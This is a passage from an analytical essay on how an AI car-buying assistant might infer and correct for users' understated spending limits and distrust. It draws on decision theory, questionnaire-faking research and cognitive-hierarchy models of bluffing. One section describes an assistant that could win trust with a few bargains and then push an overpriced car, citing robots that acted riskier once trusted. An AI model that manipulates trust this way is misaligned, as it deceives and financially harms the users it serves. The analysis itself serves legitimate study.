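These models leave out much of the buyer's situation. Fudenberg and Liang note that the AI in their model is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, and that the decision happens only once. A car buyer may well suspect that an assistant favours the seller on price but is honestly trying to find her a reliable car, and she may change her mind as she uses the assistant.

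Openness is only limited evidence that someone trusts an AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that it can be rational to hand a particular kind of problem to a moderately misaligned AI if the AI is accurate enough or can do enough that the person can't. In a survey, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that participants rated chat data as more sensitive than their emails and on average doubted that chats would stay private, yet many discussed sensitive topics with chatbots. In interviews about using chatbots for mental health, *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) found that some users believed nobody could fully protect their data and were resigned to the risk.

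### Other reasons for the same answer

A person who is clearly holding something back may have a reason other than distrust. The arithmetic above attributes the whole gap between the buyer's limit and her answer to distrust, so any other motive that lowers her answer would inflate the estimate of distrust.

Of the other explanations for hedging, a desire for privacy is the hardest to rule out. Alice, the blog reader in Cummings and colleagues' example, dislikes the watcher knowing her views, even if she expects no particular harm from him. A buyer with the same attitude would hedge her answer even to an assistant she knew was on her side.

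Embarrassment can strongly affect what people disclose, even where there is little conflict of interest. AHRQ PSNet's *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2019) summarises a survey of 4,510 patients, about 70% of whom had kept relevant information from a clinician. Their most common reasons were embarrassment and fear of judgement. Embarrassment can also push an answer the other way, as when a buyer ashamed of a small budget overstates it.

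Embarrassment can make people more open with a chatbot than with another person, while distrust can make the same people hold back. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) asked LGBTQ+ people about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. Some felt that talking to a chatbot was more private than talking to a person, while others hid their identity from it because they doubted that the company would protect their data. People who have not come out have strong reasons for both attitudes, because they want to avoid human judgement and would suffer most from a leak. Their openness with a chatbot might show how much they fear other people but reveal very little about how much they trust the company.

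Some buyers haven't settled on a limit, so "somewhere under ten" may be either deliberately vague or an honest description of what the buyer knows. Others misunderstand the system. A buyer who believes the assistant is working for her might still name a low figure because she thinks it has to show that figure to every dealer it contacts. Misunderstanding can also make people too open. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* cites surveys in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information.

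Doubts about competence, like those of the judges in Dandekar and colleagues' driving experiment, are a different kind of distrust. A buyer who thinks the assistant is bad at finding bargains may state a low budget to stop it from wasting her money.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern when somebody changes one feature of the situation and leaves the rest alone.

| Reason for the low or vague answer | A change that should make her more candid | A change that should make little difference |
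|---|---|---|
| Distrust | The assistant convinces her that it will not use the answer | It deletes the answer after using it |
| Privacy | It keeps no record and nobody else sees the answer | It keeps the answer but doesn't use it |
| Embarrassment | She can type the answer to a machine instead of telling a person | A different company owns the machine |
| Unsettled preferences | She has had time to look at some cars | A trusted friend asks the question |
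| Misunderstanding | Somebody explains what happens to the answer | A different company owns the assistant |
| Doubts about competence | She sees it find good cars for other people | It proves that it has no ties to sellers |

A buyer may have several of these motives at once, so her answers may not match any single prediction. News that a different company owns the assistant may also change her view of its competence as well as its loyalty. The tests work better on groups than on individuals, because a person who answers the same question under several conditions may guess the purpose of the test.

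### Distrust as evidence about the assistant

Users who distrust an assistant might be right. Suppose its developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is faulty, meaning that training has left it favouring sellers. Suppose also that 60% of users hedge with a faulty assistant and 30% with a sound one. Of 1,000 such assistants, 100 would be faulty and 900 sound. If each dealt with one user, 60 faulty assistants and 270 sound ones would meet a hedger. When a user hedges, the chance that the assistant is faulty therefore rises from 10% to 60 in 330, or about 18%.

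Only the ratio of 60% to 30% matters, as the same calculation shows when written in odds:

odds of a fault after seeing a hedge = odds before × (chance of a hedge if faulty / chance of a hedge if sound).

If an assistant has a 10% chance of being faulty, and users are twice as likely to hedge with a faulty assistant as with a sound one, then seeing a user hedge raises the odds of a fault from 1/9 to 2/9, which is a probability of 2/11. If users are equally likely to hedge with either, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%. Their distrust is then not evidence about the assistant, however widespread or sincere it is.

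When several users hedge, the developer has to ask where their distrust came from. If ten users hedge, each judging from her own experience, the developer doubles the odds of a fault ten times and should be more than 99% sure of one. But if all ten hedge because they read the same news story, they amount to one piece of evidence. If the story was twice as likely to appear about a faulty assistant, the estimate rises only to 18%. If it was about another company's product and would have appeared anyway, the estimate stays at 10%.

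Users' distrust often comes from common sources. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that students traced their distrust of chatbot owners to unclear data practices and past privacy violations. One wrote that corporations "never have our best interests at heart". That view may be reasonable, but someone who holds it will distrust a company's assistant equally whether it is sound or faulty.

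Research is mixed on whether people's trust in a machine depends on its actual quality. Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, cites a review of many experiments which found that a robot's performance had the largest influence on how much people trusted it. He also cites evidence that patients are reluctant to use medical AI even when it outperforms doctors. In Bhat and colleagues' simulations, trust fell when the robot's priorities differed from the person's, but only if threats were common. When the robot and the person were both extremely cautious, the person came to distrust the robot even though they wanted the same thing. The robot's caution was justified given the risks, but the person judged it by what happened, and most of the precautions turned out to be unnecessary.

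Users can see at least part of an assistant's performance, but they are poor at detecting hidden motives, which are what the car buyer worries about. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), some participants who knew little about AI overlooked a chatbot's manipulative behaviour because they doubted their own judgement or assumed the chatbot was neutral. Tone can also change how much people disclose. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) said that they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, though one felt manipulated when it offered sympathy without addressing the problem. People could therefore hedge less with a faulty assistant that seems warm than with a sound one that seems cold.

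So for faults that users can't see, the ratio is probably close to 1, and the absence of hedging should not reassure a developer. In the example, the estimate falls from 10% to about 6% when a user doesn't hedge, but only because the example assumes that users can sense a fault.

To measure the ratio rather than guess it, developers could randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant without telling them which they have. Both groups would have read the same news, so if one hedged more, something in that version's behaviour must have caused it. The cause might still be its tone, but developers could look for it in the differences between the two versions.

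### What an assistant may do with the estimate

Adding the missing amount to the buyer's answer lets a sound assistant show her the excellent car at 8, but it gives an assistant that favours the seller the number she was trying to protect. Her distrust is therefore a reason both to correct her answer and to be careful about who gets to use the corrected figure.

An assistant can also use the estimate to win her over. Bhat and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot arm acted to gain a person's trust when it estimated that her trust was low, and took riskier actions with higher rewards once her trust was high. Another system chose plans that were worse but looked more trustworthy until people trusted it enough. Such behaviour may be harmless when the robot and the person share a goal, but a dishonest buying assistant could use the same method, recommending a few bargains first and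 an overpriced car once the buyer trusted it. In Bhat and colleagues' own experiment with people, the robot gained trust by learning each person's priorities and acting on them, which is easier to defend because the person gets something she wants.

One reasonable test is whether the assistant could tell the buyer what it was doing and why. If it inferred from her answer that she was wary, it could tell her so and explain that it would search without asking for her limit, but it could hardly explain that it would sound more sympathetic before asking again.

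Some people will object to the inference itself. The buyer shaded her answer to control what the assistant knew, and an assistant that works out both her limit and her distrust overrides that choice. Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), who had sought information about sexual and reproductive health, named the risk that a chatbot would infer sensitive or incorrect facts about them. An estimate of distrust can be sensitive, because strong distrust suggests that a person has a lot to lose. It can also easily be incorrect, since a buyer with a limit of 6 who trusts the assistant completely also says 6, and the assistant would put her distrust at 3.5.

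The inference can even give her good reason to distrust the assistant more. Suppose she learns that it has been estimating her distrust, and therefore raises her estimate of the chance that it serves the seller from 60% to 70%. If the potential damage is 5 units, her distrust rises from 3 to 3.5. Asking her directly has a similar risk. In the study of students, four expressed distrust of chatbot owners only after using a tool designed to make them think about privacy. The tool may have created their distrust or only reminded them of it.

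But the assistant has to assume something about her distrust, since even taking her 6 at face value assumes she has none. The objection is strongest against an estimate that the assistant makes about her individually, in secret, and keeps. An assumption about buyers in general doesn't require a record of her. The assistant could tell her that many people name less than they would pay, and ask whether she wants to see a few cars above her figure. She could then decide whether to reveal more, though a buyer who foresees how the assistant will interpret her reply may hide her distrust as carefully as her limit.

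## When a correction does more harm than taking reports at face value

If a buyer understates her spending limit by 3 and answers 6, the assistant is right to add 3. But if a sincere buyer answers 6, the same correction makes the assistant show her cars she can't afford. Correcting every answer helps the buyers who hedge and harms the sincere ones, so whether it does more harm than good depends on how many there are of each.

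### The break-even point

Suppose a share q of buyers understate their limits by 3, the rest tell the truth, and the assistant can't tell them apart. It adds the same amount, c, to every answer. Its estimate is then too low by 3 − c for each hedger and too high by c for each sincere buyer. Squaring these errors, so that large ones count for more, and averaging them over all buyers gives

mean squared error = q × (3 − c)² + (1 − q) × c².

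With no correction (c = 0) this is 9q, and with the full correction (c = 3) it is 9(1 − q). Adding 3 to every answer therefore beats adding nothing only if q is more than one half.

The best amount lies between the two. Multiplying out the formula and collecting terms gives

mean squared error = 9q(1 − q) + (c − 3q)²,

which is smallest at c = 3q, the average hedge. If 30% of buyers hedge, the assistant should add 0.9.

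| Added to every answer | Estimate for hedgers (30%) | Estimate for sincere buyers (70%) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 too low | correct | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 too low | 0.9 too high | 1.89 |
| 3 | correct | 3 too high | 6.3 |

The second version of the formula also shows how far the assistant can overestimate q before its correction does harm. The error is the same at c = 0 and c = 6q, so any correction between 0 and 6q, which is twice the average hedge, beats no correction. If 30% of buyers hedge, the upper limit is 1.8. An assistant that believed 60% were hedging would add 1.8 and do no better than one that took every answer at face value.

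The partial correction gets every buyer's limit wrong, but it has the lowest average squared error because squaring puts so much weight on the hedgers' large errors. If an error of 2 is only twice as bad as an error of 1, the average error at q = 0.3 is 0.9 without a correction and 1.26 with the partial one. On that measure, the assistant should take answers at face value unless more than half of buyers hedge.

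Nobody has measured q for people who deal with AI assistants, but psychologists have estimated something similar for job applicants. Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues (2024), in *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data*, cite two earlier studies. One estimated that 32% of US applicants exaggerate their good points, using a survey in which a chance device told some people to give a set answer so that no single reply could incriminate anyone. The other retested applicants anonymously and found that 30–50% had raised their scores significantly when they applied. If car buyers were similar, adding the full hedge to every answer would usually do more harm than adding nothing.

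### Literal and pedagogic people

Milli and Dragan studied an early version of this choice in AI alignment, for people who adjust their behaviour to teach. In one of their examples, a robot watches someone cross a park and tries to learn from this whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

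Suppose the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that she is literal, takes this as weak evidence that the grass is forbidden. If it started with even odds, it now puts the chance at two-thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes that she is teaching, is certain that the grass is forbidden. If a robot's assumption about her is wrong, the pedagogic robot is too confident and the literal robot is not confident enough.

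Milli and Dragan prove that the pedagogic robot's mistake is never the less costly of the two. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff that the two share. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so a literal robot can't do better with her.
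- A pedagogic person changes her behaviour in a way that suits a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person does.
- The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with her.

They then tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each participant moved through a grid of tiles in three colours towards a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either harmless or deducted 2 points per tile, which made eight possible combinations. Some participants only collected points. The others knew that a learner would see their route, and that they would also receive the points the learner earned afterwards. Robot programs then estimated from each route which colours deducted points.

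As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that teachers varied, and the pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

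A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' moves far better, yet the robot that used it was no more accurate about the tiles. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which nine people each want A or B and behave in one of three ways. It shows that a model can even infer people's goals worse while predicting their behaviour better.

| | First behaviour | Second behaviour | Third behaviour |
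|---|---|---|---|
| The 3 people who want A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The 6 people who want B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model has all these rates right. The other swaps the rates for B, so that two-thirds choose the second behaviour and one-third the third. The accurate model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable. Under both models, only the second behaviour is ambiguous, because the first always means A and the third always means B. When a learner that starts with even odds on A and B sees the second behaviour, it stays at even odds under the accurate model but gives B a probability of two-thirds under the inaccurate one.

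Of the three people who chose the second behaviour, two wanted B. The accurate model assigns the three true goals a joint probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125, and the inaccurate one assigns them 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148. The inaccurate model scores higher because its error about behaviour happens to offset the learner's mistaken belief that A and B are equally common.

Developers therefore can't judge a correction by how well the model behind it predicts what buyers will say next.

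### Whether the ranking covers hedging

The theorem seems to imply that an assistant should take reports at face value whenever there is doubt. In the car-buyer example, a sincere buyer corresponds to the literal person and a hedger to the pedagogic one. The literal robot corresponds to an assistant that takes answers at face value, and the pedagogic robot to one that adds 3. An honest assistant shares the buyer's interest in an accurate estimate, so the payoff can be minus the squared error.

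| | Assistant takes answers at face value | Assistant adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere buyer | 0 | −9 |
| Hedging buyer | −9 | 0 |

The first and third steps of the proof still hold, because they concern only how well the assistant responds to the buyer. The second step fails because it requires that the buyer's adjustment not lower the payoff she shares with a face-value assistant, and hedging lowers it from 0 to −9. She hedges because she doubts that the payoff is shared. If she is right and the assistant serves the seller, the theorem doesn't apply, since it covers only games in which both sides want the same thing.

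Without the second step, the proof does not establish which mismatch is worse. In the table they tie at −9, which is why the break-even share was exactly one half. That share changes if errors in one direction do more harm. Suppose overestimating a limit is twice as harmful as underestimating it, because the buyer ends up paying too much. Adding 3 to every answer then beats adding nothing only if more than two-thirds of buyers hedge. If underestimating is twice as harmful, because the buyer never sees the excellent car at 8, more than one-third must hedge.

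The experimental finding applies to buyers better than the theorem does. In the experiment, a correction built for one type of person did badly when people varied, and buyers vary in whether and how much they hedge.

### Reading strategy into simple behaviour

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates players whose interests partly conflict, as the buyer's and the seller's do. The players go through 12 rounds of the ultimatum game described earlier, in which a sender makes offers and a receiver accepts or refuses them.

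The simplest senders either make random offers or follow a rule of offering less after an acceptance and more after a refusal, up to a limit. A receiver that expects only simple senders soon works out which kind it has met. It turns down low offers from a rule-follower to raise the next ones. It accepts anything above its own minimum from a random sender, because refusing would not change later offers.

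A more sophisticated sender can exploit this receiver by making a first offer that looks random and then paying as little as possible. The most suspicious receiver in the simulations expects this trick and gets a larger share of the money from such a sender than the simpler receiver does.

The same suspicion hurts the receiver when senders are simple. The suspicious receiver needed five rounds on average to recognise a sender that really was random, while the simpler receiver needed two. The suspicious receiver did even worse against rule-followers. The only strategic sender in its model is one that pretends to be random, and such a sender would not open with the very low offers that rule-followers make. The receiver therefore classes rule-followers as random and accepts most of their offers. Rule-followers raise their offers only after a refusal, so the offers stay low and the receiver never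 gets the evidence that would correct its mistake.

A buying assistant could get stuck in a similar way. If it assumes that every buyer understates her limit by 3, it will respond to a sincere buyer's stated limit of 6 by showing her cars that cost about 9, and she will turn them all down. An assistant whose model excludes sincere buyers can attribute her refusals to bargaining and carry on. If its model allowed for sincere buyers, it would treat her refusal of several good cars at 8 as a sign that she had meant what she said.

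Alon and colleagues suggest that a player should spread its belief over several levels of sophistication instead of assuming one, though this takes more computation. Milli and Dragan tried a mixed model of this general kind, and it did not make their robot any more accurate. Their game was cooperative and their mixture had only two types, so the result doesn't rule out the approach. The simulations by Alon and colleagues involved no people, and they propose an experiment to test whether people prone to paranoia really do overestimate how strategic simple partners are.

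### Questionnaires corrected for faking

Psychologists have been correcting what people say about themselves for much longer. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that clinicians use to assess mental illness, includes a scale called K, which measures how reluctant a person is to admit to problems. When K is high, scorers raise the person's results on certain other scales to make up for symptoms she presumably left out. The assistant does the same thing when it adds to a buyer's answer, except that the MMPI correction depends on each person's K score.

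The K correction does not seem to work. *Effects of Two MMPI-2 Validity Scales on Basic Scale Relations* compared the scores of 692 psychiatric inpatients with other evidence about their condition, including clinicians' ratings. Corrected scores did not match that evidence any better than uncorrected ones. Pearson, which sells scoring reports for the test, acknowledges that the correction doesn't improve validity and sometimes reduces it, and has put uncorrected scores back into its extended report.

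Social-desirability scales are a second way to measure how much someone distorts her answers. They ask about admirable but rare conduct, such as never gossiping, and embarrassing but common conduct, such as sometimes driving too fast. A person who claims every rare virtue is probably exaggerating, so researchers have used her score to adjust her other answers.

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, had 215 adults describe their own personalities, corrected the descriptions with two widely used scales, and compared both versions with ratings by the adults' spouses. In most cases the corrected version agreed less well with the spouse's ratings. *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection* (1996) combined the results of many studies and found that removing the effect of social desirability from personality scores left them about as good at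 predicting job performance as before.

These results could mean that distortion hardly matters, or that it matters but the scales measure it badly. *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style* supports the second explanation. It combined self-descriptions with descriptions by other people to separate real traits from the inflation peculiar to self-reports. It found that this inflation exists and would weaken the link between personality scores and performance. The scales picked up some of the inflation, but they picked up more of people's actual conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness. A correction based on them therefore lowers the scores of people who really are conscientious.

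The assistant would have the same problem if it used a questionnaire about caution to identify hedgers. A thrifty buyer with a true limit of 6 might score as high as a distrustful buyer with a true limit of 9. If the assistant then added 3 to both answers, it would overestimate the thrifty buyer's limit because of the very trait that makes her limit low.

Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, point out, however, that people tend to describe those close to them favourably. Self-descriptions and spouses' ratings may therefore agree partly because both are too favourable, which would make an accurate correction look harmful. They looked at behaviour instead, combining 41 samples with 8,980 people who had filled in a desirability scale and played games in which they could be generous or selfish. They argue that high scorers should have been less generous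 if the scales measured exaggeration, and more generous if they measured real virtue. The correlation between desirability scores and generosity was 0.04, which is close to zero, and 0.02 in games played for real money. They advise researchers to stop using the scales.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because if people who exaggerate are about as generous as everyone else, even a perfect measure of exaggeration would be unrelated to generosity. The result is stronger evidence against the scales measuring virtue than against their measuring distortion. Reviewers have also rejected the scales on other grounds. *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales* assessed them on six criteria and judged them unsatisfactory as measures of distortion, and Perinelli (2026) cites recent work that treats what they measure as a real characteristic of people.

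A newer method from Seitz and colleagues has done somewhat better. It estimates each person's tendency to fake from the same answers it uses to measure her personality, rather than from separate questions about virtue. To do this, it uses ratings of how good each possible answer would look to an employer. Strong agreement with "I am well-organized" looks good, while for "I am talkative" a moderate answer may look best. Faking and real personality therefore leave different patterns across a questionnaire. If the questionnaire measured only one trait, and faking pushed every answer in the same direction as that trait, no method could separate the two. A single question about the most a buyer would pay has this flaw.

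In a test of the method, 1,070 people answered 125 questions twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a leadership job. The 10% of participants who best matched the job advertisement received double pay. On a seven-point scale, answers in the application were an average of 0.74 points higher than the honest ones where more agreement always looked better, and 0.58 points lower where less agreement always looked better.

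Seitz and colleagues then compared each person's estimated traits in the honest and application conditions, for five traits and five selections of questions. Correcting for faking brought the application estimates significantly closer to the honest ones in 19 of the 25 comparisons, but the improvements were small. When a selection included statements that were unattractive to agree with, the application estimates were closer to the honest ones even without the correction, which then added practically nothing.

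Nearly all of this evidence consists of correlations, which limits what we can conclude from it about the buyers. Adding 0.9 to every answer leaves correlations unchanged because it moves everybody by the same amount. The questionnaire evidence is a reason to avoid correcting each person's answers separately based on a poor measure of distortion, but not a reason to avoid a single correction equal to the average hedge. A buying assistant needs that average because it has to get the level of the answers right as well as their order.

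### Checking a correction

The most direct check compares corrected estimates with true values that people can't shade, and a uniform correction needs only a few of these. Suppose developers learn the true limits of ten buyers chosen at random, and add those buyers' average hedge to everyone else's answer. If 30% of all buyers hedge by 3 and the rest don't hedge, the average hedge is 0.9, and the average among the ten will usually miss it by a little. Adding exactly 0.9 would give a mean squared error of 1.89. Using the ten buyers' average instead raises that by a tenth on average, to about 2.08, which is still well below the 2.7 from taking answers at face value.

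True limits are hard to determine, however. A purchase shows only that the buyer's limit was at least what she paid, and the correction itself can influence what she pays. If an assistant adds 3 to every answer and shows people expensive cars, some sincere buyers with a limit of 6 will talk themselves into paying 7, which makes it look as if they had understated their limits. Developers can guard against this by correcting the answers of only a random half of buyers and comparing how many in each half return their cars or sell them within a year.

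The assistant can also check a correction by changing the stakes and seeing whether the corrected value stays the same. For the buyer who says 6 at full weight and 8.4 at a weight of 0.2, the right corrections are 3 and 0.6, and both give 9. If the assistant wrongly assumed a distrust of 5, it would get 11 and 9.4, and the mismatch would reveal the mistake. There would also be a mismatch if it corrected a sincere buyer with a limit of 6, since she says 6 both times and adding 3 and 0.6 gives 9 and 6.6.

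Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If a buyer hedges by 3 out of habit, whatever the weight, taking her reports at face value passes the test but still gets her value wrong by 3.

In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, two groups of army officer trainees, 57 and 62 people, filled in desirability scales when they applied for their programme and again three years later. Their scores were generally higher when they applied, but their ranking stayed much the same. A stable ranking can't show whether a uniform correction is right, because adding the same number to every score never changes the ranking.

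The remaining check is a placebo test, which applies the correction method to people who have no reason to hedge, such as buyers spending a fixed allowance that the assistant already knows. A sound method should find almost no hedging among them. If it classifies 30% of them as hedging, it is measuring something else, such as thrift.

Seitz and colleagues ran a test of this kind on simulated questionnaires and found that allowing for faking made the estimates no worse when nobody faked. In *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025) applied the method to 3,046 real job applicants and to a group of employees who took the test with little at stake. The method adjusted scores in the direction expected from faking. But applicants and employees are different people, and nobody knew their true scores, so this comparison can't show that the adjusted scores were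 more accurate.

Placebo groups, like the comparison groups in experiments, can mislead when their members hedge even though they were expected not to. The method would then correctly detect hedging, but developers might mistake this for an error and discard a good correction. None of these checks shows how buyers will answer once they know the assistant adjusts what they say.

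## What happens when people foresee the correction

Asking the buyer for her limit at two weights worked because she treated the two questions differently. She said 6 at full weight and 8.4 at a weight of 0.2, from which the assistant inferred a distrust of 3 and a limit of 9. But her answer at 0.2 mattered far more than she thought, because the final estimate was 1.25 times that answer minus 0.25 times her full-weight answer.

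A buyer who realises this has no reason to be more candid at the low weight. Suppose she assumes that both answers will count in full and shades both by 3. She says 6 twice, and the assistant concludes that her limit is 6 and that she doesn't distrust it. Asking again at a weight of 0.6 doesn't reveal the shading, because she says 6 again, and three equal answers fit the formula perfectly for a buyer who isn't shading.

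If she knew the exact formula, and nothing else depended on her answers, she could mislead the assistant even more. Every thousand she takes off the low-stakes answer lowers the estimate by 1,250, and every thousand she adds to the full-weight answer lowers it by 250. Her best answers are therefore 9 − 1.25 × 3 = 5.25 to the low-stakes question and 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 9.75 to the other. The estimate falls to about 4.1, which is further from the truth than the 6 she would have given an assistant that made no correction. But these answers imply a distrust of about −5.6, which looks odd, so a buyer who wanted to avoid suspicion would do better to give the same answer twice.

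Cen and colleagues describe a similar problem on social media. If a platform notices that people choose their likes strategically, it may start to track how long they pause on each post, expecting pauses to be sincere. Once users learn this, they change how they scroll, and the platform has to look for another signal. Waiting before using the data probably doesn't help either, because users think about how a platform will use their behaviour but not much about when. By the same reasoning, the car-buying assistant couldn't make a question low-stakes by promising not to act on the answer until next month.

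Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can end up worse off when it improves its model of users to recognise more types of user. A strategic user may behave in a way that the platform misreads to her benefit. When the platform starts to read that behaviour more accurately, she may move even further from what she would sincerely do. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

The assistant can respond to each new form of shading with a new correction, and buyers can respond to that correction in turn. Whether a correction is worth making depends on where this regress ends and how much we can still learn from the answers at that point.

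### A buyer and a seller who model each other

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) follow the regress for several steps in a simulated market. A buyer standing between an apple and an orange walks to one and eats it. Her payoff is the fruit's value to her minus the distance she walked. A seller who watched her then sets a price for each fruit, and she buys one more. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

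The apple is worth r to her and is d steps away. Walking to the apple gives her r − d, and walking to the orange gives her (10 − r) − (10 − d), which is d − r. A buyer who thinks only about this choice therefore picks the apple whenever r is more than d. If she walks 8 steps to an apple, it must be worth at least 8 to her, and the seller can charge her just under 8 for the next one.

Alon and colleagues number their players by how deeply they reason, starting from −1. Each player assumes the other is exactly one level below.

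| Level | Player | What the player assumes | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | The seller isn't watching | Picks the fruit that pays more now |
| 0 | Seller | The buyer is at level −1 | Takes her choice at face value and sets prices to match |
| 1 | Buyer | The seller is at level 0 | Sometimes picks the fruit she likes less, so that the other becomes cheaper |
| 2 | Seller | The buyer is at level 1 | Ignores choices that a bluffing buyer would make anyway |
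| 3 | Buyer | The seller is at level 2 | Behaves much like the level-1 buyer |

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5. At level −1, she walks to the orange for a payoff of 0.5. This reveals that she values oranges at 9 or more, so the next one will cost her almost that much. At level 1, she takes the apple for a payoff of −0.5. Bluffing lowers her immediate payoff by 1, but the seller now thinks she likes apples and charges less for the orange. When the apple is within about 2 steps, the level-1 buyer picks it whichever fruit she prefers.

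The level-1 buyer bluffs more subtly when the apple is further away. When it is 7 steps away, a level −1 buyer switches to the apple once it is worth more than 7 to her, but a level-1 buyer waits until it is worth about 7.5. If the apple is worth 7.2 to the level-1 buyer, she picks the orange, and the seller wrongly infers that the apple is worth less than 7 to her.

Alon and colleagues measure how much a choice reveals in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their buyers choose with some randomness, but for simplicity, suppose they don't, and that the apple is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 10. If the two fruits are equally far away, a level-−1 buyer's choice reveals which one she prefers, which is one bit. If the apple is 1 step away, she picks it 90% of the time, and her choice carries about 0.47 bits on average.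 The level-1 buyer always picks an apple that close, so her choice carries no information. In the simulations, too, bluffing reduced the information most when one fruit was close, because a buyer gives up little by bluffing there.

The level-2 seller knows this, so when a buyer picks a very close apple, it ignores her choice and charges the same prices whatever the exact distance. It gives her choice more weight as the apple gets farther away, because bluffing would require a longer walk. If she walks a long way to an apple, the seller treats this as very strong evidence that she likes apples, because a bluffing buyer would have taken the nearby orange.

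The level-3 buyer can mislead the seller a little when the fruits are about equally far away. Otherwise she has to bluff like a level-1 buyer, or the suspicious seller will overcharge her for the fruit she prefers. Her choices reveal about as much as the level-1 buyer's. In this market, the first bluff and the seller's reaction to it cause most of the damage, and deeper reasoning adds little more.

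The car buyer can easily state a limit of 6 instead of 9, just as it is easy to choose the nearby apple. Walking away from a good car is harder, like taking a long walk to a fruit. A suspicious seller would therefore pay more attention to the cars she turns down than to the limit she states.

### How far ahead people think

Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels. That estimate comes from a different model, in which people who don't think about others at all are at level 0. The scale above puts those people at −1, so the average would fall between 0 and 1. Many buyers would then see why they should shade an answer, but few would foresee how the assistant responds, because that requires level 3, four steps up from the bottom.

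Deep reasoning also takes a lot of computation, because each level multiplies the number of problems a player has to solve by the number of types the other player might be. With ten possible types, a level-3 player has to solve 1,000 problems.

But people can use a trick without working it out themselves. Parents in Cambridge had years to learn how the school district treated their rankings, and car buyers could read online that they should give the assistant the same number every time. The estimate of 1.6 therefore predicts how buyers would answer a new assistant better than how they would answer one that has been in use for years.

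### An opponent who may not exist

The seller in this market is an opponent because it earns more when the buyer pays more. Alon and colleagues stress that modelling another mind leads to deception only when the two sides' payoffs conflict. A buying assistant may be entirely on the buyer's side, even if she fears that their interests conflict.

A seller that ignores a possible bluff protects its own income, but an honest assistant that ignores a possibly shaded answer serves the buyer worse, because it has to guess what she wants from what other buyers want. She may then decide that it isn't listening to her and trust it even less. Telling her that it is honest may not help, since a dishonest assistant would say the same.

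An assistant could also meet buyers who reason more deeply than it can follow. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence for players in that position. Such a player can't work out what a more sophisticated opponent is doing, but it can notice that the opponent's behaviour doesn't match any type it knows. It then stops relying on its inferences and switches to a defensive policy, such as leaving the game even though this lowers its own payoff, so that the opponent no longer gains by exploiting it. In simulations of two games, including the repeated ultimatum game, this led to more equal outcomes.

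The detector would be useful to a buying assistant. Answers of 9.75 at full weight and 5.25 at low weight fit no buyer in the assistant's model, so the assistant should not calculate a limit from them. But the detector would miss a buyer who says 6 both times. Alon and colleagues accept that a deeper reasoner can plan around the detector too, although she has less freedom to exploit the player who uses it. They add that an oversensitive detector would flag deception where there is none.

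The threat suits an honest assistant much less well. A player that punishes a real exploiter may deter the next attempt, but an assistant that punished a frightened user would confirm her fears. It could instead set her answers aside and tell her it had done so.

### If everyone distrusts the assistant equally

The fruit market has only one buyer, so it doesn't cover what happens when an assistant fits its correction to a whole population. Frankel and Kartik, whose model supplied the car formula, consider a decision-maker who does this repeatedly. She estimates how people's data relate to what she wants to know, people adjust to the resulting rule, and she estimates the relationship again from fresh data.

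In the simplest case, every buyer has a distrust of 3 and the assistant knows it. It gives answers full weight and adds 3. It seems that a buyer who foresees this should say 3 instead of 6, so that the estimate comes out at 6. But that would make her worse off. With the correction, her total is

3 × (answer + 3) + (answer − 9)² / 2.

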